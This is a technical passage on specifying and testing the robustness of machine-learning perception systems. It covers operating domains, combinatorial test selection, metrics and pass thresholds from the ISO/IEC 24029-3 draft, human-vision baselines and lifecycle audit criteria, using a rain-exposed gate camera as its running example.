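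In the last stage, each row becomes the context of a requirement. In their example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position, under all conditions in a numbered row of the grid. Each requirement combines the expected performance with the context in which it must hold. A requirement for the gate might read: "The camera shall detect a person in the gate's path at 3 to 8 m, in rain of 7.6 to 50 mm/h, at 5 to 50 lux, with water drops on up to 20% of the image." It still needs a metric and a threshold, but it already answers Tamponi and colleagues' questions of robustness "of what" and "to what".

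### One requirement or two

AMLAS, which shares an author with the position paper, calls for separate performance and robustness requirements. For example, a performance requirement could be to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a robustness requirement could be to "perform as required" in the defined range of lighting conditions. To find robustness requirements, AMLAS suggests considering variation within the domain (such as differences between patients), external influences on the input, and the technology's known failure modes.

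Shahbeigi and colleagues object that performance and robustness are inherently coupled. AMLAS already couples them in principle, since "as required" refers back to the performance requirement, but this connection is easy to overlook in practice. The SMIRK team followed AMLAS and specified, among other things, that the system may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, but its robustness requirements contain no numbers. One of them is that the system shall identify pedestrians regardless of their size in the image.

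It is unclear whether the 7% limit applies to small pedestrians separately or only to all pedestrians together. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is a child, and a model misses 60% of the children and 1% of the adults. It misses 6.9% of all pedestrians, so it passes if the limit applies only to the whole group. It would fail a requirement that sets the same limit for the context "children, up to 50 m".

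The coupled form is therefore better for requirements that have to be tested. It also allows a lower level of performance in some contexts, which Gariel and colleagues consider acceptable for rare and less dangerous situations. However, it can produce a large number of requirements. SMIRK has six performance requirements, and combining each with all 252 rows would give 1,512. AMLAS's separate list of variations is still useful as a first step, before the developer decides which contexts need their own requirements.

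### Counting the combinations

The gate camera's operating conditions cover five weather states, four light levels, three lens states and three distances. Varying these one at a time takes 12 test conditions. One is a baseline in dry weather and daylight with a clean lens at 3 m, and the other 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 each differ from it in one respect. These tests can miss failures that occur only when conditions combine, such as rain and darkness. The ISO/IEC draft therefore requires testing each perturbation by itself where possible, as well as "meaningful combinations", a phrase it does not define.

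Testing everything would take 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 conditions. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values. Each of the five weather states has to meet each of the four light levels, so this takes at least 5 × 4 = 20 conditions. Twenty are also enough here, because the lens states and distances can be distributed over those 20 so that all their pairs occur as well:

| | Above 2,000 lux | 50 to 2,000 lux | 5 to 50 lux | Below 5 lux |
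| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | Clean, 3 m | Drops, 15 m | Dirt, 8 m | Clean, 3 m |
| Rain up to 7.6 mm/h | Drops, 8 m | Dirt, 3 m | Clean, 15 m | Drops, 8 m |
| Rain of 7.6 to 50 mm/h | Dirt, 15 m | Clean, 8 m | Drops, 3 m | Dirt, 15 m |
| Fog | Clean, 3 m | Drops, 15 m | Dirt, 8 m | Clean, 3 m |
| Snow | Drops, 8 m | Dirt, 3 m | Clean, 15 m | Drops, 8 m |

Software testers call such a selection a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate them, including ACTS and PICT. Each of the 20 conditions needs many images.

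The selection relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures come from interactions of only a few factors. The table can miss failures that require three factors to interact. Heavy rain with failed lamps appears only once, with a dirty lens and a person 15 m away. The same weather with drops on the lens and a person at 3 m, who is in much more danger, does not appear. Covering every combination of three values would take 60 conditions. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) mentions empirical studies in which covering combinations of four to six values came close to exhaustive testing. With only four attributes, covering every combination of four values means testing all 180 conditions.

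The meaning of "all pairs covered" also depends on how the tester divides the conditions into attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the gate's developer treats weather and light as one attribute with 20 states, covering all pairs takes 20 × 3 = 60 conditions instead of 20, and the guarantee is stronger. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of attributes as well as the coverage figure.

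For the gate, a sensible plan combines the 20 conditions in the table with the 12 single-change conditions, which show what caused a failure in a combined test. Three conditions are in both sets, so the total is 29. The developer can then add the few triples that experts fear or that appear in field reports, starting with the person at 3 m in heavy rain and darkness. If images for all 180 conditions are easy to simulate, running the full set once is worthwhile because it shows which failures the smaller set misses. *M$^3$-Test* uses a complete set of combinations for the same purpose.

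### Which combinations to drop

The safest reason to drop a combination of conditions is that it cannot occur. Fewer combinations are impossible than one might expect. For example, the lens can have water drops on it in dry weather because it stays wet for a while after the rain stops.

A developer can also drop a combination that another measure handles. If the gate stays open whenever the lamps fail, the developer can drop the darkest light level. That leaves 135 combinations, and 15 conditions are enough to cover all pairs. The model's test is smaller, but somebody now has to test the lamp monitor.

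A model that passes in heavy rain may still fail in light rain, because conditions that are harder for people are not always harder for a sensor or model. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with lidar, a laser sensor, in artificial rain of 20 to 120 mm/h. The number of laser points returned from the target fell at first but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, apparently because the facility used different nozzles, which changed the drops. The developer should test at least both ends of a range before skipping the middle.

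A condition can be called irrelevant because it is rare only if the possible harm is small. Snow with failed lamps may occur on one night a year, but the gate could still hit someone that night. A lack of images is never a reason to call a condition irrelevant. If collecting them would cost too much, the condition should be recorded as untested, with cost given as the reason.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, criticises combinatorial selection itself because it ignores how often each condition occurs. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on the opposite mix. With Germany's actual ratio of cats to dogs, it would be 90.7%. An average over the 20 gate conditions has the same flaw, since it gives snow as much weight as dry weather.

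Wiesbrock concludes that results from combinatorial testing are not valid without statistical information about the target environment. This is true of average performance across conditions, but it is too strong a claim if each condition has its own threshold. A model that misses half the people in snow has failed in that condition, however rarely it snows. The developer should use the 20 conditions to look for weak spots and a representative sample to estimate performance in everyday use.

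### Common faults in the description

A common fault is to define the domain in terms that nobody can measure, such as "normal weather". The appendix of *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a standard for railway data, grades fog, rain and snow as "strong", "low" or "no", so two people may label the same drizzle differently. But it also suggests measuring the sun's position by its elevation, which anyone can calculate from the place, date and time.

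A list of perturbations copied from a public benchmark may not match the conditions of use. It might include random pixel noise that the gate camera never produces and leave out headlamps shining straight into the lens. Good average results on public images can also hide weaknesses. Zendel and colleagues used their hazard checklist to annotate two popular datasets for stereo vision, which estimates depth from a pair of images, and compared six algorithms on them. The algorithms did clearly worse at the hazards than on average. A benchmark is still a useful source of ideas if the developer checks every entry against the domain and then looks for what is missing.

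A severity level without physical meaning is the hardest fault to spot, because "severity 3 of 5" looks like a measurement. Shahbeigi and colleagues define the severity of lens scratches circularly, calling a scratch "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. A requirement to detect pedestrians despite a "high" scratch is then impossible to meet by definition, and the same scratch would count as "low" for a better model. The length of the scratch and the share of the image it blurs do not depend on the model.

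Even a number with a unit can mislead if it describes an equipment setting instead of the actual condition. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from a German rain facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced average rates of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. A model that passed at the 50 mm/h setting had therefore passed in rain averaging only about 31 mm/h. The requirement should give the rain rate measured between the camera and the person, and the test report should name the instrument used to measure it.

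## Choosing the measure and the pass threshold

A requirement that specifies the rain rate, light and distance for the gate camera still lacks a metric and a threshold. The metric comes first, because a threshold of 95% could refer to the share of people detected, of alarms that were justified or of frames without errors.

Gariel and colleagues, who trained a detector for nearby aircraft, do not think any single statistic is enough. They suggest separate maximum rates for misses and false alarms, a minimum accuracy for the detected object's position, and further limits for particular weather, light and distances. The gate also needs separate limits for misses and false alarms, because a camera that reports a person in every frame would miss nobody but would prevent the gate from ever closing.

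*Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin et al.), a report from the French project PRISSMA on automated road transport, requires an acceptance threshold for every quantitative indicator and a check that the threshold is relevant. A note beside this requirement raises the question of how to demonstrate that the chosen indicator is correct, and the final version leaves it open. The best available answer is to trace both the indicator and the threshold back to the harm an error causes.

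### Three measures with a pass mark

In the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, ISO/IEC describes three measures that can have a threshold:

| Measure | Formula | The model passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance drop | D = performance in normal conditions − performance under the perturbation | D is below the maximum drop |
| Share of test cases failed | F = failed cases ÷ all cases | F is below the maximum failure rate |
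| Probability of violation | V = probability that a randomly drawn perturbation breaks the required behaviour | V is below the critical probability |

Suppose the gate's developer has 200 images of a person seen through a clean lens and adds simulated water drops to a copy of each. The model detects the person in 196 of the clean images (98%) and 186 of the copies (93%), so the performance drop is 5 percentage points.

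To measure the share of failed cases, the developer might count a case as failed if the drops change the model's answer. If the model loses 12 people whom it found before and finds 2 whom it had missed, the answer changes in 14 of the 200 cases, or 7%. The share of people found falls by only 5 percentage points, because the 2 gains cancel 2 of the losses. Counting changed answers does not require labels, so the developer can use hours of unlabelled footage. However, a person whom the model misses both with and without the drops counts as a passed case.

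The choice between these two measures often depends on the available images. Comparing answers case by case requires pairs of images that differ only in the perturbation, and such pairs are rare for real rain. A performance drop can be measured on two separate sets of images, one dry and one rainy, as long as the rain is the main difference between them.

To estimate the probability of violation, V, the developer draws drop patterns at random from a model of how rain lands on the lens. If 30 of 10,000 patterns hide the person from the detector, V is about 0.3%. The estimate depends on how realistic the patterns are. Simple sampling is also impractical for rare failures, since 10,000 draws will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million. The draft mentions multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For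 example, six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give one in a million.

For deliberate attacks, the draft proposes measuring the misclassification rate with a fixed limit on how much the input can be changed. This is also a share of failed cases, but an attack algorithm picks the cases. The draft also suggests that low uncertainty in the model's outputs indicates robustness. This is less convincing, because a model that is confidently wrong in fog would score well.

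### Scores that only rank models

The draft allows separability and curvature scores only for comparing models. Separability estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the model's answer. Suppose the score for "person" is 2 points ahead of the score for "no person", and this lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change in the image. Then flipping the answer takes a change of at least 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 units. Curvature measures how strongly the surface formed by the model's outputs bends, and its use assumes that a simpler surface means a more robust model.

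ISO/IEC gives little reason for the restriction, but it is sensible. The unit measures the distance between two grids of pixel values, so nobody can say whether a threshold of 0.5 units is enough for a wet lens. Slightly brightening the whole picture can be a larger change by this measure than a drop that covers a child's head. Neither score measures whether the model's answer is correct, but both can help a developer choose between two versions of a model that already works.

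### A floor or a maximum drop

Suppose one detector falls from 98% in dry weather to 91% in rain, and another falls from 92% to 89%. With a floor of 90%, the first passes and the second fails. With a maximum drop of 5 points, the results reverse, because the first loses 7 points and the second loses 3. ISO/IEC's rule for performance drops has no floor, so under that rule the second detector would be robust and the first would not.

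The floor is the right criterion for the gate because the danger in rain depends on how many people the camera misses there. The first detector misses 9 in 100 and the second misses 11. The first detector's better performance in dry weather does no harm. If the maximum drop were the only rule, a developer could pass by making the model worse in dry weather.

For the library's people counter, the drop may matter more. The library can correct the totals if the camera always misses 8% of visitors. But if it misses 2% in ordinary daylight and 9% in low sun, December will look quieter than it was, and correcting the totals would require knowing when the sun was shining through the doors.

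Setting both a performance floor and a maximum drop is appropriate when errors are dangerous and people adjust their behaviour to the model's usual performance. A driver whose assistant catches 98% of signs on dry roads may stop looking for them and not start again when it rains. The floor limits how many signs the assistant misses, and the maximum drop limits how far its performance falls below what the driver expects.

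When misses are rare, a drop in the detection rate can look small in percentage points. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one point, but it means ten times as many misses. A limit on the miss rate is clearer in such cases.

### From a system target to a model threshold

A safety target usually concerns whole events, such as a missed sign, while the model produces an answer for every frame. Suppose a car may miss at most one sign in 1,000, and each sign is visible in ten frames. If one detection is enough, the car misses a sign only when the model misses it in all ten frames. If the errors are independent, a miss rate of 50% per frame is good enough, because 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. If the errors always occur together, for example because rain spoils all ten frames, the miss rate per frame must be at most 0.1%.

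Most cases lie in between. If c is the share of encounters in which all frames fail together and p is the miss rate per frame in the others, the car misses a sign with probability c + (1 − c) × p¹⁰. With c at 0.05%, p can be as high as 47%. With c at 0.2%, no value of p is good enough. The developer should therefore find out how often whole encounters fail before spending money on improving single-frame results.

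Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a full derivation for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign:

1. A missing warning is a minor hazard, because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. An analysis of the possible causes gives the sign detector a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, since an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average.
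3. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them.
4. The system therefore misses a sign if the model misses it in 7 or more images. For independent images with a miss rate of p, the probability is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
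5. This sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the threshold at 10%, which uses only a quarter of the allowance.

Aviation has traditionally assigned failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, which does the same thing every time. A finished model also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Pai argues that a probability is still justified because the images vary, so the model's errors occur with some frequency in use.

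The 10% miss rate is meaningful only together with the rule of 6 detections in 12 images. If one detection were enough, a miss rate of 49% would be acceptable, but a single false detection could trigger a false warning. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and admits that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. An earlier analysis of the same system required only 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%.

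Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence to set the threshold, as long as nobody relies on that assumption in verification. This approach works only if the testers also check whole encounters. Suppose a model misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and detects the rest every time. Its miss rate per image is 10%, so it meets the threshold, but the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times as many as allowed. Pai's list of requirements includes the target for whole encounters, and an auditor should insist on seeing the test result for that target.

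The order of the errors can matter too. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and another 5 lead to a crash. A miss rate of 14% over 100 frames therefore causes a crash if the misses are consecutive, but the software keeps track of the car if they are scattered. A criterion can account for this by specifying the permitted pattern of errors. For example, *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) suggests requiring the correct class in at least 4 out of 5 frames.

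*The missing link* (2021), a template for safety arguments, uses a "linking expression" to derive the probability of a dangerous sequence from errors in single frames. This expression may differ between conditions. For the car and the sign, it could be p¹⁰ in dry weather and p in heavy rain, so the two conditions would have very different thresholds.

When a developer adds sensors, it also matters whether their errors are independent. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an engineer describes running several algorithms and sensors in parallel to get "reasonable requirements on every perception component". Two cameras that each miss 3% of people will both miss a person in 0.09% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 3% of cases if fog makes them miss the same people. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics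 for how much the errors of several detectors or cameras overlap on the same objects. A developer who wants to count a second camera towards meeting a requirement should measure this overlap in the worst weather.

Some systems are too complex for a formula. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes simulations of aircraft encounters that vary the detector's field of view and detection probability and record near mid-air collisions. The simplified detectors in these simulations caused more near-collisions than the real networks did, so thresholds derived from them would probably be too strict, which is safer than too lenient.

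Pai's derivation does not cover perturbations, although Pai suggests reserving part of the permitted error for them. One way to do this is to weight the miss rate in each condition by the share of people who walk through in it. Suppose the gate camera may miss 0.1% of people overall, 95% of people walk through in dry weather, and the camera misses 0.05% of those. This leaves 0.1% − 0.95 × 0.05% = 0.0525% for the other 5%, who come in heavy rain, so the camera may miss at most 1.05% of them. At that limit, a person would be 21 times as likely to be missed in heavy rain as in dry weather, which the operator may well find unacceptable.

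### Taking the threshold from human vision

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from what people can still recognise. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either. They turn this into two kinds of requirement:

- **Correctness-preservation:** within the range of change that people tolerate, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
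- **Prediction-preservation:** within that range, the model must keep its answers as consistently as it does under barely noticeable changes. This requires no labels.

The human data therefore determine how severe the perturbation may be, and the permitted drop is always zero.

Hu and colleagues measured severity with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original image survives. They could not use the settings of an image editor because the same brightening makes a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read. They defined visual change as 1 − VIF, or zero if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture, so it runs from 0 for no degradation to 1 for complete loss.

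Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness, on about 2,000 people recruited online. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose between "car" and "not car". Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image, giving 80,000 answers in total. The researchers then used a statistical test to find the degree of visual change at which people's performance dropped significantly.

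People maintained their accuracy up to a visual change of 0.98 for blur and 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for random shifts in colour. Random subsets with 60% of the images gave similar results, so a developer can reuse these limits for new images of the same kind. The limits do not carry over to other kinds of images, as the limit for frost was 0.61 on a set of very small, low-resolution pictures.

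None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result sounds worse than it is. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was right on 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of the noisy ones. Given the reported statistical uncertainty, it would have needed an accuracy of about 100.5% on the noisy images to pass, which is impossible. Other failures reflected a real loss of accuracy, such as that of a model called RLAT, which fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

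The zero-drop rule is too strict for most uses because it treats a half-point loss the same as an eight-point loss. The range of severity is the more useful part of the method, and a developer can combine it with a minimum performance level derived from the harm.

### Later results and objections

Hu and colleagues expected some readers to find human performance too hard for models to match, and suggested that training on suitably altered images might help. The same group (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* by retraining a standard ResNet50 on about 12,000 images. The model's average accuracy over the full range of one type of blur rose from 47% to 65%, which was still below human performance.

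The main experiment had 7,718 participants and covered 14 kinds of image change and 16 object categories. No model matched people's accuracy across the full range of distortion, from none to complete, and the gap was widest for blur. But under heavy Gaussian noise, which randomly alters pixel values, the three best models were more accurate than people.

This last result is the first reason to doubt that human performance should set the threshold. If the threshold stops where people fail, a model can pass without handling conditions that a better model can handle. The second reason is that the conditions that are difficult for people differ from those that are difficult for models. Four types of noise affected people about equally, but under heavy noise the models performed better on some types than on others. If the developer tests only one type because all four affect people about equally,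 the model may fail on another.

A more serious objection is that the limit of human vision may not be a safe threshold. In heavy rain at night, an attendant might be unable to see a child in the gate's path. A threshold based on human vision would then set no requirement for the camera, even though the gate still closes in those conditions.

The people in the experiment also differ from the people a system replaces. The short viewing time was meant to make the comparison with a neural network fair, but an attendant watches a moving picture for several seconds and could probably cope with a worse image. Measuring attendants would give a wider range and a stricter requirement. VIF works for noise and blur but not for geometric changes such as a tilted camera.

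Human vision is still a good minimum where a model takes over a visual task from people. A blurred image is a poor justification for a missed detection if an attendant would easily have seen the person. But this minimum is a bad reason to stop testing at the point where people start to fail.

### Four grounds for a threshold

A developer can justify a threshold by the risk, by human performance, by the system that the model replaces or by what the model achieves. Suppose these give the following limits for the gate camera in heavy rain:

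| Ground | Reasoning | Permitted misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 200 people a year are in the gate's path in heavy rain, and it may hit one in five years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human performance | An attendant at a monitor misses 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| System replaced | The old light barrier missed 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| What the model achieves | The model missed 1 in 400 in a trial | 1 in 400 |

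The model is twice as good as the attendant, but it would hit people more often than the operator accepts and five times as often as the old barrier.

Risk is the only ground that starts from the harm. It works well in aviation, where each severity class has a number. The "high-risk" label in the EU AI Act has none, so the provider has to estimate the harm and decide how much is tolerable. The severity class can also be wrong. In Pai's example, the hazard is minor because the pilots are looking out for the sign. If they come to rely on the warning, the same failure becomes more serious.

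Comparing a new system with people or with its predecessor avoids having to decide how much harm is tolerable, but somebody still has to choose the comparison. Régnier and colleagues use the French GAME principle ("globally at least equivalent") to require in one place that an automated vehicle be as safe as a human in an equivalent situation, and in another that it be as safe as existing or comparable systems. These standards could be very different for a shuttle that replaces a tram. Because the principle concerns overall safety, it may also allow the new gate camera to do worse in rain if it does better in other conditions.

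The report also cites an EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, derived from accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and notes that each use may need its own value. For example, a slow shuttle on a campus should be much safer than a truck on a motorway. Such figures need checking before use, because the report converts 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles into 0.0000069 deaths per kilometre, which is a thousand times too high.

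The model's own performance is the weakest basis for a pass threshold, because any result would then pass. The ISO/IEC draft nevertheless allows something close to this. If the developer sets no threshold at the start of the project, the draft requires one during development that takes a baseline measurement of performance into account. Such a threshold is reasonable for checking that a new version is no worse than the last one, but it cannot show that the last one was good enough.

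For the gate, the operator should choose a threshold of 1 in 2,000, because the new camera should not make the entrance more dangerous. If the model cannot meet this threshold, the operator can fit a pressure-sensitive edge that stops the gate on contact, or leave the gate open in heavy rain. Either option reduces the harm, unlike relaxing the threshold to 1 in 400.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

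For each of its three measures with a pass mark, ISO/IEC requires the developer to set the threshold "ahead of the assessment". A developer who already knows the results can pass both the detector that fell from 98% to 91%, by choosing the 90% floor, and the one that fell from 92% to 89%, by choosing the five-point limit. The same developer could also switch to a more favourable metric or leave out the heaviest rain. Each choice might look reasonable in the test report, and an auditor would have no way of knowing that the developer had seen the results before making it. The threshold therefore needs a date, a written reason and an approval from before the test.

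A developer who uses a baseline should take it from development images, not the final test, because the model cannot fail a threshold taken from its own result on that test.

The developer can still change a fixed threshold for a good reason. The draft requires new thresholds when the developer discovers new risks during development. A slower gate would also justify a higher miss rate per frame, because the camera gets more frames in which to see the person. The reason must hold regardless of the model's score. If the developer has already seen the test results, the new threshold should apply to a new set of recordings.

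## Dividing the requirement among the phases

Suppose the gate camera's model meets its threshold of 1 missed person in 2,000 in heavy rain. The gate could still hit somebody. Everyone in the test recordings may have worn a hood, while many real visitors carry umbrellas, which hide their heads and shoulders from a camera above them. Or a technician may remount the camera a metre higher after release, so that umbrellas hide more than before. The developer could have found the first problem before release by comparing the recordings with footage from the gate, but not the second, because the camera had not moved yet.

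The developer therefore has to split the requirement into claims for different phases:

- Verification shows that performance holds under the stated conditions.
- Validation shows that those conditions and the tests match the real use.
- Operation shows that the conditions persist, and that something safe happens when they do not.

If it is unclear which phase a claim belongs to, the developer should check it in the earliest phase that can produce the evidence, and again later if the result could change. For example, the gate must stay open when the weather sensor fails. The developer can test this before release by unplugging the sensor, but a relay may stick after two years, so the operator has to repeat the test.

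### A guarantee and the confidence that it applies

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) quantify the first two claims in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They compute the lowest success rate a system can have if its perception errors stay within certain ranges. Then they collect data in a new environment and compute the probability that the errors there stay within those ranges. The result combines both numbers, for example "with 75% confidence, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

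In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. Verification gave a minimum success rate of 58%. In the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the validation confidence was between 65% and 78% in four trials. The researchers then biased the position estimates by ten different amounts. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero every time. The 58% minimum had been calculated correctly, but it relied on assumptions that no longer held once the bias was added.

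The experiment leaves out the hardest cases, smaller biases for which it was unclear whether the guarantee still applied. The confidence is also a median over all the agent's positions, so it can be much lower in up to half of them. A gate camera scored this way could get a good overall result because of its dry days and still be unfit for use in rain.

Peper and colleagues also found that wider error ranges lower the guaranteed success rate but make a new environment more likely to fit within them. The same trade-off applies to the gate. A test with water drops on up to 20% of the image is harder to pass than one with up to 5%, but the real lens is more likely to stay within the 20% limit.

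### What the ISO draft requires at each stage

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 sets out duties for every stage from inception to retirement. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Stage | Mandatory ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and metrics; set thresholds and justify them (or set them during development) | Work top-down; describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations, with reasons |
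| Design and development | Describe the data in order to define the assessment scheme and thresholds; set new thresholds for new risks | |
| Verification and validation | Cover as much of the domain as possible with representative data; test each part against its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of the test data independent of the training data |
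| Deployment | In any check of new hardware or software, include the effects of changed arithmetic where applicable | Check that the new hardware or software does not violate the thresholds |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect data representative of the use; test with the thresholds from verification and validation; set the frequency according to the risk assessment | |
| Continuous validation (only for models that keep learning) | Test the updated model on both the old and the new data distribution; record the results; set the frequency according to the risk assessment | |
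| Re-evaluation (if planned) | Repeat the earlier assessments; document how the model and the domain have changed | Use different data that represent the domain at that time |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment, which can help in designing the successor |

At every stage, the developer must also identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness. These duties apply only to developers who claim to follow the standard.

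The deployment row is too weak because ISO/IEC only recommends checking whether the thresholds still hold. Developers often train a network on a powerful computer and then round its numbers so that it fits on a cheap chip inside the camera. This rounding can change the network's outputs. The gate's developer can avoid the problem by running the final verification on the camera itself.

The operation row is also incomplete, because it requires regular checks but no particular action when a check fails. Elsewhere the draft allows a system to hand control to an operator but sets no deadline for the handover. The developer therefore has to add a safe response to failed checks.

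### The same thresholds, at intervals set by the risk

Reusing the thresholds from verification and validation is a good rule, because an operator who could choose new ones might relax them whenever performance declined. However, the rule is hard to apply to rare conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 passages without a miss. If 200 people a year are in the gate's path in heavy rain, collecting those passages would take 30 years.

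A much smaller test can still reveal a large deterioration. Suppose the operator pulls a dummy through the gate 60 times under a sprinkler and investigates after any miss. If the camera still misses 1 in 2,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If it has deteriorated to 1 in 20, the test has about a 95% chance of revealing it. A pass means only that nothing has gone badly wrong, so it cannot replace the original verification.

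The draft adds nothing about frequency except that high-risk applications would need more frequent assessments. The operator can work out a test interval from the harm an unnoticed failure would do. At a miss rate of 1 in 20, the camera would miss ten people a year in heavy rain. With a yearly test, all ten could be in danger before anyone noticed, while a monthly test would reduce this to about one. If one is still too many, the gate needs a pressure-sensitive edge rather than more testing.

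### How an assumption becomes a criterion

Each criterion depends on assumptions that its own phase does not test. Ashmore and colleagues call for verification results that clearly identify their assumptions and limitations. Identifying the assumptions is more useful if someone is then required to check them.

AMLAS does this for the boundary between the model and the rest of the system. Its safety argument for the machine-learning component includes the assumption, labelled A1.1, that the safety requirements allocated to that component are correctly defined. The evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system, so the people responsible for that safety case can see what they still have to show.

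The same approach works between phases. Suppose the gate's use-case requirement R4 is: "The gate shall not close on a person in rain of up to 50 mm/h." Three of its criteria might be:

| Identifier | Criterion | Untested assumption | Owner | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R4-VER-1 | The model misses at most 1 in 2,000 people at 3 to 8 m in rain of 7.6 to 50 mm/h | The people in the recordings resemble those at the gate | Test engineer | Test report naming the model and data versions |
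| R4-VAL-1 | Umbrellas are at least as common in the recordings as at the gate in such rain | The camera keeps its height and angle | Safety engineer | Counts from three months of footage |
| R4-OP-1 | A painted mark stays within 2% of the image width of its original position, or the gate stays open | The position check works | Site technician | Log of positions and gate states |

The assumption in each of the first two rows leads to the criterion in the next row. Umbrellas are only one way the recordings could differ from real use, so R4-VER-1 will need several validation criteria.

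The operational criterion still lacks some details. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, each monitored condition should specify:

- the assumption;
- the signal and how often it is updated;
- the threshold;
- the response and its deadline;
- who confirms or resolves the event.

For R4-OP-1, the camera could measure the mark's position once a second and hold the gate open within another second if the mark has moved too far. The technician would then decide when the gate may close again. The deadline matters because a check that ran only at midnight could leave the gate operating all day with a displaced camera.

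The last assumption, that the position check works, could require another criterion, and so on indefinitely. A safe default avoids most of these further criteria. If the gate stays open whenever the check returns no result, a crashed check is inconvenient but not dangerous. A check that always reports "in position" would still be dangerous, so the technician should occasionally tilt the camera on purpose to test the check.

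### Identifiers, owners and parent requirements

An auditor can use the identifiers to check whether every phase has at least one criterion for R4. They also let the developer trace a failed test back to the requirement at risk.

The link from a criterion to its parent requirement matters most when the criterion cannot be met. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) recommends using test results to inform decisions about the whole system, especially if the system places unrealistic requirements on the model. If no available model can meet R4-VER-1, the test engineer can follow the link to R4 and consider other ways of protecting people, such as the pressure-sensitive edge.

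Machine-learning teams have to set up these links deliberately. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues noted that the usual machine-learning workflow lacks the formal, traceable breakdown of requirements found in traditional safety-critical software development. The numbered rows that Shahbeigi and colleagues use for operating conditions can help, because a criterion can refer to a row instead of repeating the rain rate and light level. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that uses Jira, a common requirements management tool, to support continuous compliance. A spreadsheet is enough for the gate if somebody keeps it up to date. For example, when the developer installs a new model, the old test report no longer supports R4-VER-1, so the criterion should return to "open".

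### The Certification Readiness Matrix

A test can have a complete set of links and still be a poor test. Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* that traceability is among the easiest aspects of an AI system to audit and robustness among the hardest. Their white paper came out of an October 2021 workshop held by Germany's BSI, TÜV-Verband (an association of testing companies) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI.

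The paper proposes a Certification Readiness Matrix. Its rows are the phases of the AI life cycle, along with the system's surroundings, such as the organisation and the physical world. Its columns are seven aspects: security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability and explainability, traceability, and risk management. Each cell can have a score from 0 (an audit is impossible) to 10 (a full audit is possible). The robustness column covers natural variation, while attacks belong under security.

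Traceability, risk management and, in part, performance scored highest, because auditors can largely adapt existing methods. Most of the remaining work concerned security, safety, robustness and interpretability. According to the paper, breakthroughs that would allow full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

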